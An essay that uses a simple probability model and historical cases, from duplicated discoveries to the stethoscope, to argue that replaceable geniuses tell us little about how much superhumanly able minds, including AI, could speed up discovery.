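1. When someone makes a discovery, somebody else usually makes it too within a few years, or would have done if the first person hadn't published.
2. So discoveries arrive when their prerequisites are in place, meaning the earlier discoveries and tools they depend on, and individual genius has little effect on the pace.
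3. So minds more able than any genius would have little effect on the pace either.

Kelly defends the first two steps. He compares discovery to a lottery in which the greatest discoverers hold the most tickets, and he concludes from Isaacson's estimate about relativity that even Einstein could make an inevitable discovery only "maybe 10 years" early. Fortune (2026) also criticises the fixation on individual genius, in an article on the "collective brain", the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna's term for the knowledge a society shares.

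Kelly's *Thinkism* argues for something close to the third step, but for a different reason. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence can solve problems by itself. He says that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new without a particle collider. His argument would hold even if nobody had ever duplicated a discovery. *The Thinkism Fallacy*, on Kelly's blog The Technium, adds that imaginative or persistent people often succeed where the smartest don't.

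Some sceptics do use history to argue for the third step. They say that von Neumann was about as able as people get, yet his achievements were fairly small advances on what others had done, and he couldn't cure the cancer that killed him. They therefore see no reason to expect an AI to do much better.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that discoverers are replaceable but still expect a great deal from better minds. In *The future of AI is already written*, they argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. Their examples include the modern method of making aluminium, which Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered independently in 1886. Yet they expect full automation to bring an unprecedented age of invention.

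In a passage that Haggstrom (2014) discusses, Bostrom values a discovery only for the time it saves, since someone would have made it later anyway. He therefore suggests that a mathematician might do more for mathematics by helping to develop AI or enhance human minds, so that the next generation could make deeper discoveries.

### One genius among 1,000 researchers

A simple model shows why the third step doesn't follow from the first two. Suppose 1,000 people are working on a problem. In any year, 999 of them have one unit of chance each of solving it, and the last, a genius, has 100 units. If the expected wait for a solution is one year with all of them at work, then:

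expected wait in years = 1,099 ÷ total units of chance

Without the genius, the total falls from 1,099 units to 999, and the expected wait rises by about five weeks, to 1.1 years. Even with her there, one of her colleagues would solve the problem first 91% of the time, so a historian could fairly call her replaceable. But if 1,000 people like her joined the 999 others, the total would be 100,999 units and the expected wait would be four days, about 92 times shorter than with just one of her.

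Removing the genius makes little difference because so many other people are working on the problem, but that has no bearing on how much more would be achieved by minds like hers. Malcolm Gladwell, quoted by the writer Dominic Basulto, calls the genius "merely an efficient source of insight". "Merely" seems wrong, because the genius in the model is as efficient as 100 of her colleagues.

Even short delays add up when each discovery depends on the one before. If every step in science had taken 10% longer, people would have needed 330 years to make the progress they made in the last 300.

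The model assumes that the 1,000 geniuses work independently, which is optimistic. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that research can be limited by how well the work can be divided and coordinated, as well as by the amount of effort. If 1,000 geniuses achieved only as much as 32 independent ones, the wait would be about three months instead of four days. That would still be almost four times faster than with one genius.

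### When extra minds don't help

Two changes to the model give very different results:

| Version of the model | With one genius | With no genius | With 1,000 geniuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 year | 1.1 years | 4 days |
| Every solution also needs a ten-year experiment | 11 years | 11.1 years | 10 years and 4 days |
| The other 999 people have no chance | 11 years | Never | 4 days |

In the second version, Kelly is right about thinkism, because 999 extra geniuses save less than one year out of 11. They could save more time only by finding a quicker experiment. In the third version, progress stops without the genius, because none of her colleagues can solve the problem.

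The first two versions matter most for the sceptic's argument because the genius is about equally replaceable in both, yet adding more people like her makes an enormous difference in one and very little in the other. We therefore can't tell which version is closer to the truth just from knowing that geniuses are replaceable. To defend the third step, a sceptic needs evidence about experiments and other bottlenecks, which the number of duplicate discoveries doesn't provide.

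The table covers more minds like the genius, but the sceptic's claim is also about minds above her. Suppose we replace her with a mind as far above her as she is above her colleagues. Her advantage raised the chance of success from one unit to 100. A second advantage of the same size might multiply the chance by 100 again, add another 99 units, or add nothing because she was already at the ceiling.

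| Effect of the second step up in ability | New mind's units of chance | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the chance by 100 again | 10,000 | 5 weeks |
| Adds another 99 units | 199 | 11 months |
| Adds nothing | 100 | 12 months |

The historical record would be the same in all three cases, because no such mind contributed to it. We therefore can't use it to find where greater ability stops helping.

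### Who duplicates whom?

People who make the same discovery usually have similar ability and training. Kelly describes an example from the Second World War, when secrecy kept rival groups of nuclear scientists apart. The physicist and historian Spencer Weart found that six teams had independently worked out the same formula, which helps determine whether a nuclear chain reaction can keep going. One team was in France, one in Germany, one in the Soviet Union and three in the United States.

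No single team was necessary for the formula, but the scientists working on chain reactions in France, Germany and the United States included the Nobel laureates Frédéric Joliot, Werner Heisenberg and Enrico Fermi. The case shows that leading physicists could replace one another, but it is weak evidence about what a mind far above all of them would have done.

If a mind with 100,000 units of chance had worked alongside the 999 ordinary researchers, it would have solved the problem first 99% of the time. The frequent duplication of discoveries is therefore good evidence that no one alive at the time was that far ahead of everyone else, but it does not show whether such a mind is possible.

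Chimpanzees, too, may have invented the same thing more than once. Groups in West Africa and in Cameroon, about 1,700 kilometres apart, both crack nuts with stones. If they invented the technique separately, no particular chimpanzee was essential to it. Even so, a mind above a chimpanzee's could add much to what chimpanzees can do.

Counting the people who had an idea can also hide large differences in what they could do with it. Kelly reports the inventor Danny Hillis's rough estimate that of every 10,000 people who think of a possible invention, about 1,000 imagine how it might work, 100 plan the details and ten build a device that works. Someone with an even chance of getting through each of those three stages, instead of one chance in ten, would be 125 times as likely to turn the idea into a working device, but she would still add only one to a count of people who had the idea.

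### The problems nobody solved

Records of past discoveries contain only the problems that people solved. Suppose a field has 1,000 problems, and people solve 400 of them, including 300 that two or more people solve independently. A historian would find that 75% of the discoveries were made more than once, and might conclude that individual ability hardly matters. But the percentage would be the same no matter how many problems were left unsolved. Some of those problems might require data that nobody has yet, and others might be too hard for any human.

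Lists of famous open problems are more informative because they show where many able people failed, although they omit questions that nobody has thought to ask. Pierre de Fermat stated his last theorem around 1637, and Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994. But Wiles relied on mathematics that didn't exist for most of that time, so we can't tell from the wait of more than 350 years whether people lacked the ability or the prerequisites. A better mind might also have developed the necessary mathematics sooner.

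The delay without a particular genius also depends on how many other people are at work. With 100 units of chance, her absence would have these effects:

| Ordinary researchers on the problem | Effect of removing the genius |
|---|---|
| 9 | The wait is 12 times as long |
| 999 | The wait is 10% longer |
| 99,999 | The wait is 0.1% longer |

She is equally able in every row. This weakens another argument for a low ceiling, that science now employs far more people than in 1905 but has produced no new Einstein. If the number of able rivals has grown, we would expect each leader to be ahead by less, even if the leaders are as able as ever. Scientists may also have already made the easier discoveries.

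### Discoveries that came decades early

Some writers on AI draw the opposite conclusion from history. They take discoveries that came decades early, such as Einstein's general relativity, as evidence that small gains in ability near the top bring very large returns.

This argument assumes that an early discovery is a sign of superior intelligence, but there are often other explanations. Greek philosophers argued in the fourth century BC that the Earth is a sphere. Chinese scholars generally thought it was flat until Jesuit missionaries introduced the idea of a spherical Earth around 1600. It would be absurd to conclude from this lead of about 2,000 years that every Chinese astronomer in that time was less intelligent than Aristotle. Chinese astronomers started from different assumptions than the Greeks and asked different questions.

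An unusual interest can also put someone far ahead. In the early 1960s, Osamu Shimomura discovered a green fluorescent protein while studying how a jellyfish glows, a subject few other people were working on. Biologists now attach the protein to other proteins to track them inside a cell, but it became widely useful only about 30 years after he discovered it.

Chance played a large part in the invention of the stethoscope. In 1816, the French doctor René Laennec was reluctant to put his ear to a young woman's chest. He remembered that sound travels well along a solid object, as in a children's game with a piece of wood, so he rolled some paper into a tube. Doctors had been listening to chests for about 2,000 years, and any of them could have tried a tube.

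Lucky guesses can look like genius. In the first century BC, the Roman poet Lucretius wrote that heavy and light objects would fall equally fast through empty space, and that many early kinds of creature had died out because they couldn't feed themselves or reproduce. But he also thought the Sun was about as big as it looks. If 1,000 writers each made one bold guess and 1% of the guesses were right, ten writers would seem far ahead of their time, even if none of them knew more than the rest.

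One person making several discoveries far ahead of their time, on problems that many able people were trying to solve, would be better evidence of exceptional ability. If luck alone gave one scientist in 1,000 such a discovery, only one in a million would make two. Einstein arguably made two, with light quanta and general relativity. But the calculation assumes that one success doesn't make another more likely, and Einstein's early work brought him university posts and more time for research.

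Luck still probably doesn't explain all of Einstein's lead. But even if intelligence explained all of it, that would show only that more intelligence kept leading to better results up to his level.

### How far do prerequisites set the pace?

History is much better evidence about prerequisites. Kelly and a statistician compared 53 prehistoric inventions that arose separately in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in east Asia and Australia. The inventions appeared in nearly the same order in all three regions, with a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation fell to 0.85 when they included the Americas, where 22 of the inventions also arose.

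The dates of prehistoric inventions are uncertain, and some of the order is trivial, since people have to make thread before they can make cloth. But the similarity is too strong to dismiss, and it suggests that prerequisites largely determine the order of inventions. Still, the same kind of mind can go through a similar sequence at very different speeds. People in Mesopotamia were writing by about 3200 BC, more than 2,000 years before writing began in Mexico.

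To find out what limits the speed of discovery, we can compare the date when a discovery became possible with the date when someone made it. Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train OpenAI's language model GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022. If training it with less computing power was impossible, smarter researchers could have trained it only about two years sooner without more chips.

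The materials for a stethoscope had been available since antiquity, but the idea was missing. A mind that systematically considered simple ways to examine a patient might have invented it many centuries earlier. Long gaps like this are evidence that more or better thinking could have sped up progress a great deal. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people may have had little use for an invention until other things changed.

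Many prerequisites are the results of thought. Hall and Héroult's method of making aluminium needed cheap electricity, which came from generators based on a discovery Michael Faraday made in 1831. If ten discoveries have to come in sequence, and each takes a year in the basic model, one genius more or less would hardly matter. But 1,000 geniuses would make all ten in about 40 days, because each discovery depends only on the one before it. They would have far less effect if the missing prerequisite were a new particle collider or the result of a long clinical trial.
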